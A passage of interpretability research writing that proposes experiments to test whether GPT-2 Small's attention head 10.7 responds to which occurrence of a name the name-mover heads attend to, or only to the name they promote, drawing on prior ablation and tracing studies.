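An experimenter could freeze the attention weights of heads 9.6 and 9.9 and replace only the values they read at "Mary" with those from the same position in a copy of the sentence with the two names swapped throughout. The name movers would then write "John", but any positional information in their output would still indicate the position of "Mary" in the original sentence.

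McDougall and colleagues' replacement experiment similarly changed the output that 10.7 received while the name movers continued to attend to "Mary". But the new output came from sentences about three unrelated people, so it could have changed the positional information as well as the name. The loss of preference for "Mary" therefore doesn't show which of the two mattered.

McDougall and colleagues partly tested whether head 10.7 responds to a name that is promoted without any head attending to it. In their test of the weights, an unembedding direction alone made 10.7 favour the matching word for nearly all of the vocabulary. On the name task, adding the unembedding direction of "Mary" to the query raised the head's attention score for "Mary". No head had to attend to the name to produce the added signal, so these results show that 10.7 can respond to promotion alone.

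These results don't show that promotion alone produces the usual amount of attention. To test this, an experimenter would have to silence the name movers, promote "Mary" by the same number of logits in another way, and compare head 10.7's attention weights in the two cases. Researchers could run a more natural version on ordinary text by comparing 10.7's attention to words promoted by heads with its attention to words promoted equally strongly by MLPs.

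A weaker response to artificial promotion wouldn't prove the routing view, because the missing part of the signal might represent the name in another form. To check, the experimenter could restore that part from a run in which the name mover copied "Mary" from a different position. If the change of position doesn't affect where head 10.7 attends, the signal probably represents the name.

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) repeated a name in name-task sentences by adding a remark such as "Mary was happy" between the two clauses. GPT-2 Small's average logit difference fell from 3.48 on the ordinary task to 2.12 with two mentions of "Mary" and 1.23 with three. The same name movers still promoted the right answer. Nainani and colleagues focused on these heads and the ones that feed them, not on the suppressing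 heads.

To test 10.7 with these sentences, an experimenter could force the name movers to attend first to one "Mary" and then to the other, and measure how 10.7 divides its attention. This would test the value of T directly. If 10.7's preference moved with theirs, its query would have to contain information about which "Mary" they read. If its preference didn't move, that would be a serious failure for the routing view, since both occurrences promote the same name, though 10.7 could still respond to positions in some other setting.

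The experiment should use the full model. When Nainani and colleagues ran the original name-task circuit with everything else ablated, its logit difference was 2.72 with two mentions of "Mary" and 3.17 with three, well above the full model's. The ablation had removed information about the repeated "Mary", so the circuit detected only the repeated "John". This made the task easier and changed how earlier heads attended. S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John" in the full model, but strongly favours "John" in the circuit.

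The experiment also needs to balance the order of the names. Head 2.2, which normally attends to the previous word, responds much more strongly to whichever name came first, and the model does better when that name is "Mary". Otherwise, an experimenter could mistake this effect for head 10.7 following the name movers.

Researchers could train a simple classifier to identify which "Mary" a name mover attended to, using only head 10.7's query. They should choose the name mover's attention at random for each sentence. Otherwise the classifier could succeed by using the S-inhibition signal or the general layout of the sentence, both of which help predict where a name mover would attend. They also have to keep the strength of the promotion constant, because attending to one occurrence might make the name mover promote "Mary" more strongly than attending to the other.

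Successful decoding wouldn't show that 10.7 uses the information. Franco and Crovella (2024) point out that most earlier heads write at least something into the directions that any later head reads. A classifier might therefore find traces of a name mover's attention that have no effect on 10.7.

Franco and colleagues' tracing method could help with this because it recalculates a head's attention to every word each time it removes a candidate signal. It can therefore detect signals that act by reducing attention to competing words. The method could identify which parts of the name movers' output make head 10.7 attend to "Mary", including parts outside the unembedding direction. Researchers could then check whether any of those parts changes when the name mover attends to a different occurrence of "Mary", and whether swapping that part moves 10.7's attention from one occurrence to the other.
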